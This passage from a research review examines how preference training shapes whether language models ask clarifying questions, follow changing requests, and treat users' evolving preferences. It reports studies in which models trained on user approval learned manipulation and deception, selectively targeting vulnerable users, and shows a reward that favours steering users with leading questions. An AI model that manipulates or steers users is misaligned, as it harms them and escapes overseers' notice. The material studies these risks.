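The size of these effects depends on how the simulated users behave. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 77.3% in shop customer service with users who readily volunteered information, and 41.3% with less patient users who often refused to answer.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 16,596 sessions from a deployed agent product, collected over ten weeks and each containing at least two user messages. Two AI judges looked for later messages in which the user corrected, completed or changed the original request. Among the sessions on which both judges strictly agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user had communicated and what they wanted. The sessions with a mismatch used more tool calls and received lower quality scores.

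This makes it unlikely that the problem exists only in simulations. But the 23.7% includes some users who had changed their minds, so it is not the rate at which the product guessed wrongly. The method would also miss people who gave up without complaining, and the company has not released the data for others to check.

### How much of this comes from RLHF?

The split-instruction, evolving-intent and Drift-Bench++ studies all test finished models. Because they vary only the conversation, they can reveal a weakness but not which stage of training produced it. Tack and colleagues conjecture that models mostly learn to use whatever context they receive, while a changing request requires them to discard some of it.

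RLHF is only one possible cause of this guessing. Supervised fine-tuning may also contribute, since only 11.8% of the samples in UltraChat contain a question from the assistant. Training with automatic checkers usually starts from a complete problem and rewards the final answer, so it does little to encourage questions. Developers trained the models in these benchmarks with various mixtures of these methods, and often didn't publish the details.

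Limited ability probably matters too. GPT-5.4 and its two smaller versions did about equally well on single mathematics problems, but the smallest model's performance dropped considerably more when the request changed. A preference for finished answers alone would not explain that difference. Tack and colleagues improved a small model by training it with GRPO on conversations with changing requests, so the learning algorithm does not seem to be the obstacle.

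*Grounding Gaps* comes closest to isolating preference training because it compares versions of the same model, but it varies how much DPO the model received, not what the labels rewarded. A more decisive experiment would train copies of one model with the same algorithm on the same prompts and responses, changing only whether the labels favour a clarifying question when the prompt leaves out something important. It would need to test the copies on both complete and incomplete requests, because a model that always asked questions would do well if tested only on incomplete ones.

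## Can the same algorithms teach a model to ask and to follow a changing request?

We can calculate the effect of changing only the labels in the cover-letter example. Labellers who saw a single response preferred the finished letter to the question 75% of the time. Suppose they instead judge after one more exchange, in which the applicant answers the question and the model uses the answer to write a letter, and they now prefer the question 60% of the time. The objective is unchanged, and the reference model still asks the question 20% of the time.

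| β | Probability of the question, judged at once | Probability of the question, judged one exchange later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 27.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 36.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.0004% | 93.5% |

With $\beta$ at 0.5, the odds of writing the letter are 4 × (0.4/0.6)², or 1.78 to one, so the model asks the question 36% of the time. The bottom row shows that optimisation can also exaggerate a preference for asking. There the model asks 94% of the time, although two in five labellers would have preferred the letter straight away.

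### Labels that wait for the next turn

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tried this with short factual questions. Some were ambiguous, such as one about "football" that could refer to either of two sports. Their data came from NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches, and AmbigQA, which adds other readings of those searches, with their answers. Each acceptable answer represented a user who had meant the reading it answers.

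They produced the preference labels in four steps:

1. A model wrote six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. A simulated user who wanted a particular answer replied to each clarifying question.
3. Another model used the reply to give a final answer.
4. Each response was worth the share of users who ended up with the answer they wanted. Ties went to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

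They then trained on the resulting pairs with the ordinary DPO loss. For comparison, they ranked the same clarifying questions with a reward model trained on judgements of single responses. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how well the models' answers matched the ones users wanted.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| DPO, single-response reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
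| DPO, labels from the final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The later labels added about 5 points. All the models in this table always ask, so the gain shows that they learned to ask better questions but can't show whether they learned when to ask.

A separate version could choose between asking and answering. Zhang and colleagues report that its choices were about 3% better than those of existing methods, and the Llama 2 version was the best at recognising when a direct answer would do. But that version's choices matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time. Choosing at random while asking the same number of questions scored 52.1%, and a classifier trained for the purpose scored 59.0%. This may be partly because the training labels reward asking only if the model can use the reply, which isn't the same as recognising ambiguity.

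Always asking also produced much better answers than choosing when to ask, even for unambiguous questions. This result probably overstates the value of asking, because the simulated user knew the correct answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained it, but a reply could still include clues that a real person looking for the answer would not have.

### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

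Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations. If $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ the model's next response, $f$ a possible continuation and $g$ the user's goal, the reward for the response is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

$$R^* = \text{task success} - \min(c \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + \text{engagement}$$

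Task success is measured by comparing the final product with a reference solution. The middle term penalises the text that the user has to read and write, with $c$ setting the size of the penalty, and an AI judge scores engagement from 0 to 1. Continuing the conversation for a few more turns, with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user, gives an estimate of the average.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into tokens. One response supplies code but adds unrequested steps, such as removing common words. Another asks about the user's requirements. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the first response. A reward based only on task success gave both zero, because the first response's code was wrong and the second contained no code. The multi-turn reward scored the second response much higher.

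Wu and colleagues trained four versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned the first on the highest-scoring simulated conversations, then trained it further with PPO to produce the second. They trained the third with offline DPO on ranked responses, then trained it further with online DPO to produce the fourth. The baselines were the original model with and without a prompt that encouraged questions.

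| Model | Document editing (BLEU) | Code that passes tests (%) | Mathematics (%) | Engagement in document editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46 |
| Prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62 |
| SFT | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 68 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 78 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 82 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92 |

BLEU measures overlap with a reference text. PPO did best on documents and code, and online DPO did best on mathematics and engagement, so the multi-turn reward worked with both algorithms. The paper's headline gain of 18.5% in task performance is the average of the relative gains over the prompted model on the three tasks. The largest, 32% in mathematics, is a rise from 12.5% to 16.5%.

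To test whether looking ahead helped, they varied the number of future turns in the reward from zero to three. On document editing, including future turns produced better documents, shorter conversations and more engagement than applying the same reward only to the current response. They chose two turns as a compromise between quality and computation.

In another test, 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk each worked with a model for at least eight turns to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the untrained one, and people finished 10.4% sooner. The prompted model was slower than both, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". Training had apparently taught the model something about which questions were worth asking, though some people said that the trained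 model also made them repeat themselves.

The version trained on coding also asked for clarification more often on a different task, but not very selectively. On a set of questions about short passages, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

### Following a request that changes

A model must also respond well when users revise their requests or switch tasks. Tack and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on mathematics conversations that included such changes. They rewarded only the answer to the final message and applied that reward to the whole conversation.

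After fewer than 50 training steps, accuracy on changing requests rose from 64% to 76%, recovering 12 of the 30 points lost when requests changed. Accuracy on ordinary single-message problems went from 94% to 95%. This was a small demonstration on one model and one subject, and the test conversations were of the same kind as the training ones. As in the original tests, asking questions gave the model no advantage.

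### Giving credit to the right turn

A model usually gets no reward at the moment it asks a question. In the earlier example, guessing what the applicant wants to stress gets an average reward of 0.6, while asking first leads to a conversation that gets 0.9. If training credits each turn only with its own reward, the question gets zero and scores lower than the guess. If every turn gets the score of the whole conversation, the question scores higher, but a pointless second question in the same conversation would get as much credit as the useful first one. Training can distinguish useful questions from pointless ones only by comparing many conversations, which gets harder as conversations get longer.

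Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, encountered this problem when they trained Qwen3 models with GRPO in simulated environments, where tasks included booking travel for someone with unstated preferences and guessing what the user was thinking of. When they credited each turn with only its own reward, training quickly collapsed. The best method scored each conversation by adding up its rewards, with later rewards counting for less, and gave every turn equal credit. With this method, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.57 across eight environments, compared with 0.51 for an unweighted sum. More elaborate ways of dividing the credit between turns made less difference.

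Starting with supervised fine-tuning, as in the classic pipeline, was also important because models trained without it stopped improving early. The trained 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.53, compared with 0.29 before training and 0.44 for GPT-4o.

Most of that improvement came in the kinds of environment used for training. In a held-out environment that tested whether models could clarify vague requests, the same model's score rose only from 1.74 to 1.81, and GPT-4o scored 1.90. Learning to get information from a simulated traveller does not seem to have taught the model much about clarifying vague requests in general.

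### When another question is not worth it

Even a useful question takes up the user's time. Suppose again that a letter is worth 1 with the right emphasis and 0.2 with the wrong one, and that asking subtracts 0.1. If the model assigns probability $p$ to the applicant wanting to stress teaching, guessing is worth $p + 0.2(1-p)$ on average and asking is worth 0.9. Guessing is better once $p$ exceeds 0.875. A good policy therefore needs an accurate estimate of $p$ as well as a tendency to ask.

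Questions are easier to justify before a long task, such as a search by a "deep research" agent that might spend half an hour looking for the wrong thing. In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to question users before such an agent starts work. They trained it first on prepared dialogues and then with a simulated user added. A question earned more reward the more closely it matched one of the user's unstated requirements. Asking several things at once earned less, and repeated or irrelevant questions incurred penalties.

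The penalties raised the share of the model's questions that matched a requirement from 13% to 36%. That share was 18% for CollabLLM and 11% for the clarification step built into OpenAI's research agent. Better questions also led to better reports. On one benchmark, OpenAI's agent scored 36.6 without clarification, 40.3 with its own questions and 44.9 with IntentRL's.

Extra questions had diminishing returns. Going from three turns to nine raised the share of requirements the model uncovered from 14% to 27%, although a smaller share of its questions were successful. With twelve turns, it found hardly any more requirements and the reports got worse. Nine questions may be reasonable before half an hour of research, but they would be excessive for most cover letters. The simulated user answered for a fixed number of turns and could not give up, so the experiment doesn't show how many questions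 a real person would tolerate.

Luo and colleagues also replaced GRPO with supervised fine-tuning in both stages. This model asked better questions when continuing prepared dialogues but did worse in live ones, where it had to handle the results of its own earlier questions. This is the exposure bias described earlier, occurring across several turns.

### Simulated users are too easy

Nearly all this training depends on language models that play the user, and they do not behave much like people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators playing the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks. About 29% of people's messages were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulators tended to supply details at the start and were less likely to complain when the agent made a mistake.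 The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people but up to 77.8% of the time with simulators.

The people were also playing assigned roles, so real customers might differ from both groups. Still, an assistant trained on such simulators would get little practice with the vague or impatient users who make clarification difficult.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with GRPO, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. They then had 283 people compare the assistants on writing tasks.

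| Assistant's training partner | Score with the role-playing simulator | Score with the fine-tuned simulator | People's preference over the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6 ± 4.2% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1 ± 3.8% |

The two trained assistants looked equally good when tested with the role-playing simulator, but with real people, the one trained on that simulator was no better than an untrained assistant. This is another case of overoptimisation, where the policy exploits the simulated user's habits as well as errors in the reward. Using a more capable model for role-playing did not help, but using a larger fine-tuned simulator did, at least on a benchmark built from real conversations.

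CollabLLM also used a role-playing simulator, yet people preferred working with its model. The two studies used different base models, rewards and evaluations, which may explain the different results. CollabLLM's participants rated the whole interaction, while Suh and colleagues had people pick a response at every turn, which could undervalue a question that helps later.

Fine-tuning on human messages doesn't always produce the most realistic simulator. In the customer-service study, four simulators built specifically to imitate people resembled them less than the best general models did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these simulators had trouble following the detailed task instructions, which would matter less in open-ended conversation.

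A simulator can also write a realistic message that makes the wrong move. In *Intent Speaks Louder*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a simulated user who accepts an answer that breaks a stated requirement, rather than correcting it, which could reward the assistant for its mistake during training. Their simulator is told which move to make each turn, such as correcting the assistant or amending the request. It made the requested move 86.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% for the best existing specialised simulator. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) instead trains the simulator both to write the next message and to evaluate each of the assistant's responses from the user's point of view.

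Simulated users can be harder to work with than real ones. In two of UserRL's guessing games, the trained models did better with real users, who offered hints, than with GPT-4o, which mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". In one game, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.61 with GPT-4o and 0.78 with real users.

### Goals that the conversation cannot change

Even if simulated users wrote more realistic messages, their goals would still be set in advance. In IntentRL's mathematical model, the user's intent is "fixed throughout the dialogue". Each simulator in Suh and colleagues' experiment pursued one goal, which a language model had extracted from a finished conversation. Tack and colleagues' users change their requests, but the changes are scripted in advance, so the assistant's replies can't affect what they want.

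CollabLLM's document task has the same limitation. The simulated user worked from a summary of a published article, and the reward measured how closely the final document matched that article. Real participants had only a rough idea of what they wanted to write, and one praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of". If a simulated user had dropped the original plan for a better idea, the document would have moved away from the article and its task-success score would probably have fallen.

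## What if the conversation itself forms or changes what the user wants?

An applicant who has decided to stress teaching but doesn't say so in the prompt has a latent intent. Another applicant may not have thought about it, and may settle on teaching only after reading two drafts. That is a constructed intent, because it forms during the work. A clarifying question can recover a latent intent. An undecided applicant has no preference to report yet, but a question or a draft might help them decide.

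The simulated users in most training and testing have latent intents, and this is true even of the users simulated by Tack and colleagues, who revise their requests. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) comes closer to modelling constructed intent. Its simulator gives the user a tree of wants, from general to specific, and the user becomes aware of a want only when a response asks about it or happens to satisfy it. If the tree contains a story with a cat and the assistant writes about a dog, the simulator records the dog as a near miss, which can help the user recognise what they wanted. This is a reasonable model of people who know what they want when they see it. But the tree is complete before the conversation starts, so the assistant can only help the user discover existing wants, not change them.

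### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Psychologists have long had evidence that people partly build their preferences when asked for them. In three experiments reported in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered 261 male undergraduates pairs of bets. One bet in each pair had a better chance of winning, and the other had a bigger prize. The students chose the bet they preferred from each pair and later put a price on each bet separately. Those who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one.

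An interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic gives the answers of one student, who faced each question three times:

| | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 1,600 points, with a chance of 11/36 | 400 points, with a chance of 35/36 |
| Lose | 150 points, with a chance of 25/36 | 100 points, with a chance of 1/36 |
| Average result | +385 | +386 |
| Times he chose it | 0 | 3 |
| His bids | 500, 650, 550 | 400, 400, 400 |

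The student said he was satisfied with his bids and his choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, so a large prize raises the price. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*), so it isn't limited to students.

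The student chose B every time but also bid more for A every time. A developer who collected comparisons from him would fit a higher reward to B, while one who collected separate ratings would fit a higher reward to A. Neither dataset would look noisy, because his answers were consistent within each method. The experiment used unfamiliar gambles with almost equal average results, where a small influence can change which one someone prefers, so it doesn't show that people have no preferences before anyone asks. Most people's preference for a true answer over a false one is surely more stable. Their preferences about what to stress in a first cover letter may be more like those between the gambles.

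### The Fantasia argument

Jo and colleagues base their criticism of instruction tuning on constructed intent. They call a conversation a "Fantasia interaction" when the assistant treats the prompt as complete and makes decisions that the user hasn't reached yet. The name comes from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to clean a room and falls asleep, and the broom hauls in buckets of water until the room floods.

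Jo and colleagues argue that a writer usually moves from loose ideas to an outline and then to a text, but people often phrase a request as an instruction while their ideas are still loose. They do this because working out what help they need takes effort, they may assume that the model can fill in the gaps, and some of what they want is hard to put into words. An assistant trained to follow instructions then produces the finished text and skips the stages in which the user would have made up their mind. Jo and colleagues also blame the single text box, which encourages one-shot requests, and subscriptions, which make another prompt feel free.

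They describe three ways this can go wrong and sketch a measure for each:

| Failure | In the cover-letter example | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Premature execution | the assistant writes the whole letter before the applicant has decided what to stress | commitment to one version × the user's lack of clarity × the revision it causes |
| False satisfaction | the applicant likes the letter today and regrets sending it a month later | the fall in satisfaction between the end of the conversation and a later date |
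| Anchoring | the applicant keeps the draft's emphasis although another would have suited them better | similarity between the user's final text and the assistant's early responses |

Written out, the measure of premature execution is

$$M_{\text{prem}} = \sum_t e_t\,(1-c_t)\,B_{t\to T}$$

where $e_t$ is how strongly response $t$ commits to one version, $c_t$ is how clear the user is about the task, and $B_{t\to T}$ is the revision that follows. If a full draft ($e_t = 1$) leads to 30 minutes of revision, it scores 24 for an applicant with a clarity of 0.2 and 3 for one with a clarity of 0.9.

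The measure of anchoring also counts applicants who got the right letter at the first attempt, because their final text is close to the early draft too. An experiment could separate the two cases by randomly giving similar applicants different first drafts. If the final letters stayed close to whichever draft each applicant was given, that would be anchoring.

Jo and colleagues also tested two models trained to collaborate: CollabLLM and STaR-GATE, a method that teaches a model to ask clarifying questions. They wrote 11 prompts about writing, advice, mathematics and coding, ran each with and without background on the user, and judged the outputs themselves. In their view, CollabLLM often answered too early. In one prompt, a student wanted the eigenvalues of a matrix and, according to the background, didn't understand why the method subtracts λ along the diagonal. CollabLLM did the whole calculation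 without explaining it. STaR-GATE asked too much. When shown a short Python program that printed the wrong number, it asked what the user found most interesting about the code.

This evidence is thin because no users took part and at least two of the verdicts don't fit the outputs printed beside them. For a school coding project, Jo and colleagues fault CollabLLM for supplying a full solution, but in the printed reply it proposes something simpler and asks which features to start with. That reply is printed under the condition without background, yet it includes a detail found only in the background, so the outputs may have been mixed up. For a proof in real analysis, they fault CollabLLM for asking broad questions, but their ideal response begins with a question about where the confusion lies.

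### Matching help to the stage of the work

Jo and colleagues propose instead that an assistant identify the kind of task, infer which stage the user has reached, and choose from actions that suit that stage. If a writer is still framing an idea, the assistant might offer several angles or ask for the main point. At the outlining stage, it might diagram how the paragraphs connect, and once the outline is complete, it could write the draft. The interface would show the inferred stage and let the user go back. For example, an applicant who pasted in a list of points would get a letter, while one who pasted in only the job advertisement might get three possible openings.

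The assistant will sometimes misjudge the stage, and it can reduce that risk by asking for more context. Jo and colleagues write the trade-off as a cost to minimise:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[M(\hat y_t)\big] + \lambda C_t$$

$M$ is the harm done by an unsuitable response $\hat y_t$, $C_t$ is the burden of gathering more context, such as the user's impatience, and the developer sets $\lambda$. In the cover-letter example, a guess at the emphasis is wrong half the time, and a wrong guess does 0.8 of harm, so the expected harm is 0.4. If the applicant knows the answer, asking removes that harm and adds a burden of 0.1, so the assistant should ask whenever $\lambda$ is below 4.

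If the applicant is undecided and answers more or less at random, however, the expected harm is still 0.4, and asking the question only adds to it. Showing two contrasting openings might do more good, because it could help them decide. A deeper problem is that $M$ needs a suitable response to measure against. If the applicant would end up happy with whichever emphasis they saw first, it isn't clear what counts as an error. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that $M$ is hard to measure. The formula handles latent intent well but leaves the case that motivates their paper largely open.

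Jo and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that users should learn to write better prompts. They reply that people in the middle of an exploratory task often don't know what help to request. This seems right, but a user can still type "help me think this through first" without knowing what they want, and an interface could offer that as a button. A simple fix like this is the natural baseline for any trial of their proposal.

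Another objection is that people find predictable tools easier to use. The reply is that the assistant would show its reasoning about the stage, and that a system that always writes a polished draft isn't predictable either, because users can't tell whether the draft will suit them. The second point is weak, because users of such a system at least know they will get a draft. Showing the stage helps people correct a mistake, but only after the assistant has made it.

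The objection they take most seriously is that people prefer quick answers and little effort. They concede that convenience and paternalism conflict, and leave developers to decide when to override a user's immediate wish. This matters because their definition of false satisfaction means that a user's own approval can be mistaken, so somebody has to judge the conversation by another standard. A teacher could supply one for a student learning algebra, but it's hard to see who could do so for an adult who just wants the letter.

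Their paper is a position paper, and no one has yet tested the proposal with users. They say that balancing errors against questions will need careful human studies of long-term outcomes. The stakes are higher for agents that send emails or buy things, because acting too early can do harm that no revision will undo.

### Rewards that the assistant can change

A draft that anchors an applicant changes what they want by accident. Carroll and colleagues ask what happens when training rewards such changes. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. They add a variable $\theta$ for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how the person judges an action, including preferences, beliefs and mood. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$,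 and an action can change both the outside world $s$ and the person:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

In one of their examples, Diana is lying tired on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. A nudge makes her energetic. If the trainer does nothing, she stays tired or becomes tired again. When tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and inaction at +10. When energetic, she rates a nudge at +100 and inaction at −100.

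A developer who assumes that Diana's preferences are fixed will simply add up her ratings as they come in. Over three steps, constant nudging earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing earns 30. The training therefore favours changing Diana, against the wishes she had at the start. Other ways of scoring the same three steps give other answers:

| Whose judgement counts | Always nudge | Never nudge |
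|---|---|---|
| Diana's at each moment | 100 | 30 |
| Diana's at the end | 300 | 30 |
| Diana's at the start (tired) | −300 | 30 |
| The energetic Diana's throughout | 300 | −300 |

The example has the same mathematical structure as the earlier one about Bob and the conspiracy theories. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but the other system to leave Bob alone, and no rule based only on the numbers can produce both results.

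Carroll and colleagues compare eight candidate rules. Several fail on a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet but would be miserable as one. An assistant that serves his present ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

| What the system maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Ratings at each moment | rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
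| Ratings by the person's final self | ignores every earlier objection |
| Ratings by the person's initial self | can lock in old preferences, and pushes Derek into poetry |
| Ratings by the self who would have developed without the system | gives up on helping people improve on that course, and still pushes Derek |
| Ratings at each moment, with no effect on how preferences develop | often permits nothing except inaction |
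| The rating of the current step only | can still reward quick influence, such as clickbait, and can't plan |
| Ratings by one chosen self | somebody has to choose, and the result may still be Derek's |
| An outcome that no possible self rates below inaction | often permits nothing except inaction |

The last and most cautious rule allows a policy only if the person, in every state they could be in, would like it at least as much as having no help from the system. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other policy improves on for one of these selves without being worse for another. Diana's tired self prefers inaction to any nudge, so the trainer must do nothing, even though her energetic self would rate that at −300.

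The failures in the table come from constructed cases. They prove that none of the eight rules is safe everywhere, but a developer could still find one that works for booking travel. The analysis also relies on a clear definition of inaction, which is harder to give for an assistant that has just been asked to write a letter. However, Carroll and colleagues assume full knowledge of each person's possible reward functions, and choosing between the rules is difficult even then.

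### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings meant to resemble practical use. The models reliably learned extreme ways of winning approval, including manipulation and deception. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to recognise and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

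The problem is hard to spot when the model targets only a few users. If 2% of conversations involve a vulnerable user, a developer who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of them, and average quality scores would hardly move. The experiment doesn't measure how common such users are, because the researchers decided how the simulated ones would respond. It does show that the optimisation will find a weakness of this kind when one exists. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which used thumbs-up ratings from real users, had a milder problem consistent with the same explanation.

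### Looking further ahead cuts both ways

In the experiments with simulated users, rewarding later turns taught models to ask useful questions. The same reward can also favour steering what the user wants. Suppose that half of the applicants lean towards stressing teaching and half towards research, and that the assistant writes better letters about teaching. When a letter has the emphasis they want, applicants rate it at 0.9 if it stresses teaching and 0.7 if it stresses research. They rate a letter with the wrong emphasis at 0.2. Any question lowers the reward by 0.1.

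| Assistant's first move | Average reward for the conversation |
|---|---|
| Write a teaching letter at once | 0.55 |
| Ask a neutral question about what to stress | 0.70 |
| Ask a leading question that wins four in five research applicants over to teaching | 0.78 |

A reward for the whole conversation ranks the neutral question above the guess, as it should, but ranks the leading question above both. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the reference odds of asking the leading question instead of the neutral one by 2.2. The reward doesn't depend on why the applicants changed their minds. The leading question was good advice if the employer is looking for a teacher, but not if the assistant only steers people towards the letters it writes well.

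Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases in which one action changes a person permanently. If the changed person would give higher average ratings than the system could ever get from the original person, influence becomes the best policy once the system plans far enough ahead. But a longer horizon also captures delayed harms like those of clickbait, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. In the cover-letter case, a reward based on employers' eventual replies would penalise steering applicants into letters that fail.

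CollabLLM's document task kept the simulated user's goal fixed. This meant a better idea earned no credit, but it also gave some protection against steering, because an assistant that talked the user out of that goal would have lost reward.

### Norms for an assistant

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues take these problems as a reason to stop treating preferences as the foundation of alignment. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values. Someone deciding between two letters might consider honesty, warmth and the chance of an interview, and weigh these against each other as far as possible before choosing, but a comparison label records only the choice. Micah Carroll also co-wrote the two papers on influence, so the three papers are not independent of one another.

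People sometimes can't weigh two options against each other. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option and still not regard them as equally good. A reward function gives each option a number, so either one option scores higher or the two are tied.

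The approach they criticise is common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, drawn from work citing four influential papers, including the InstructGPT paper. It found that 79% neither defined nor described values and that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. It also reported that 53% treated values as static, but that figure deserves little weight because the annotators agreed on the question only 51% of the time.

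Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects would negotiate. On their account, a good general assistant doesn't presume to know what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It leaves room for people's values to change without manipulating them, and it respects the interests of others. Training such an assistant would not require a new learning algorithm. Labellers could judge whether a response is good assistance, and developers could train on those judgements with RLHF or a similar method.

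Preference learning has a good defence, much of it from the same paper. In narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people are usually willing to trade one value against another, so a single score represents their wishes well enough. It's often reasonable to assume that those wishes don't change over a short conversation. When people change their minds because they have learned something, a system can be designed to pursue what they would want if they were better informed. Most importantly, RLHF labels are seldom the users' own preferences. InstructGPT's labellers compared responses by how well they followed an instruction, which is already a standard for an assistant, and the comparisons were data for learning that standard.

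On this reading, an applicant's unsettled wishes don't undermine the method, because a labeller can judge that offering two contrasting openings is good help for someone undecided, whatever they end up choosing. Judging conduct from outside the conversation also weakens the incentive to steer, since persuading an applicant to choose teaching is no longer rewarded by itself. The assistant could still try to fool the labellers, whose judgements may depend on how developers phrase the question. The labellers would also need to tell advice from pressure, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that there is no obvious way to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate changes in what a person values.
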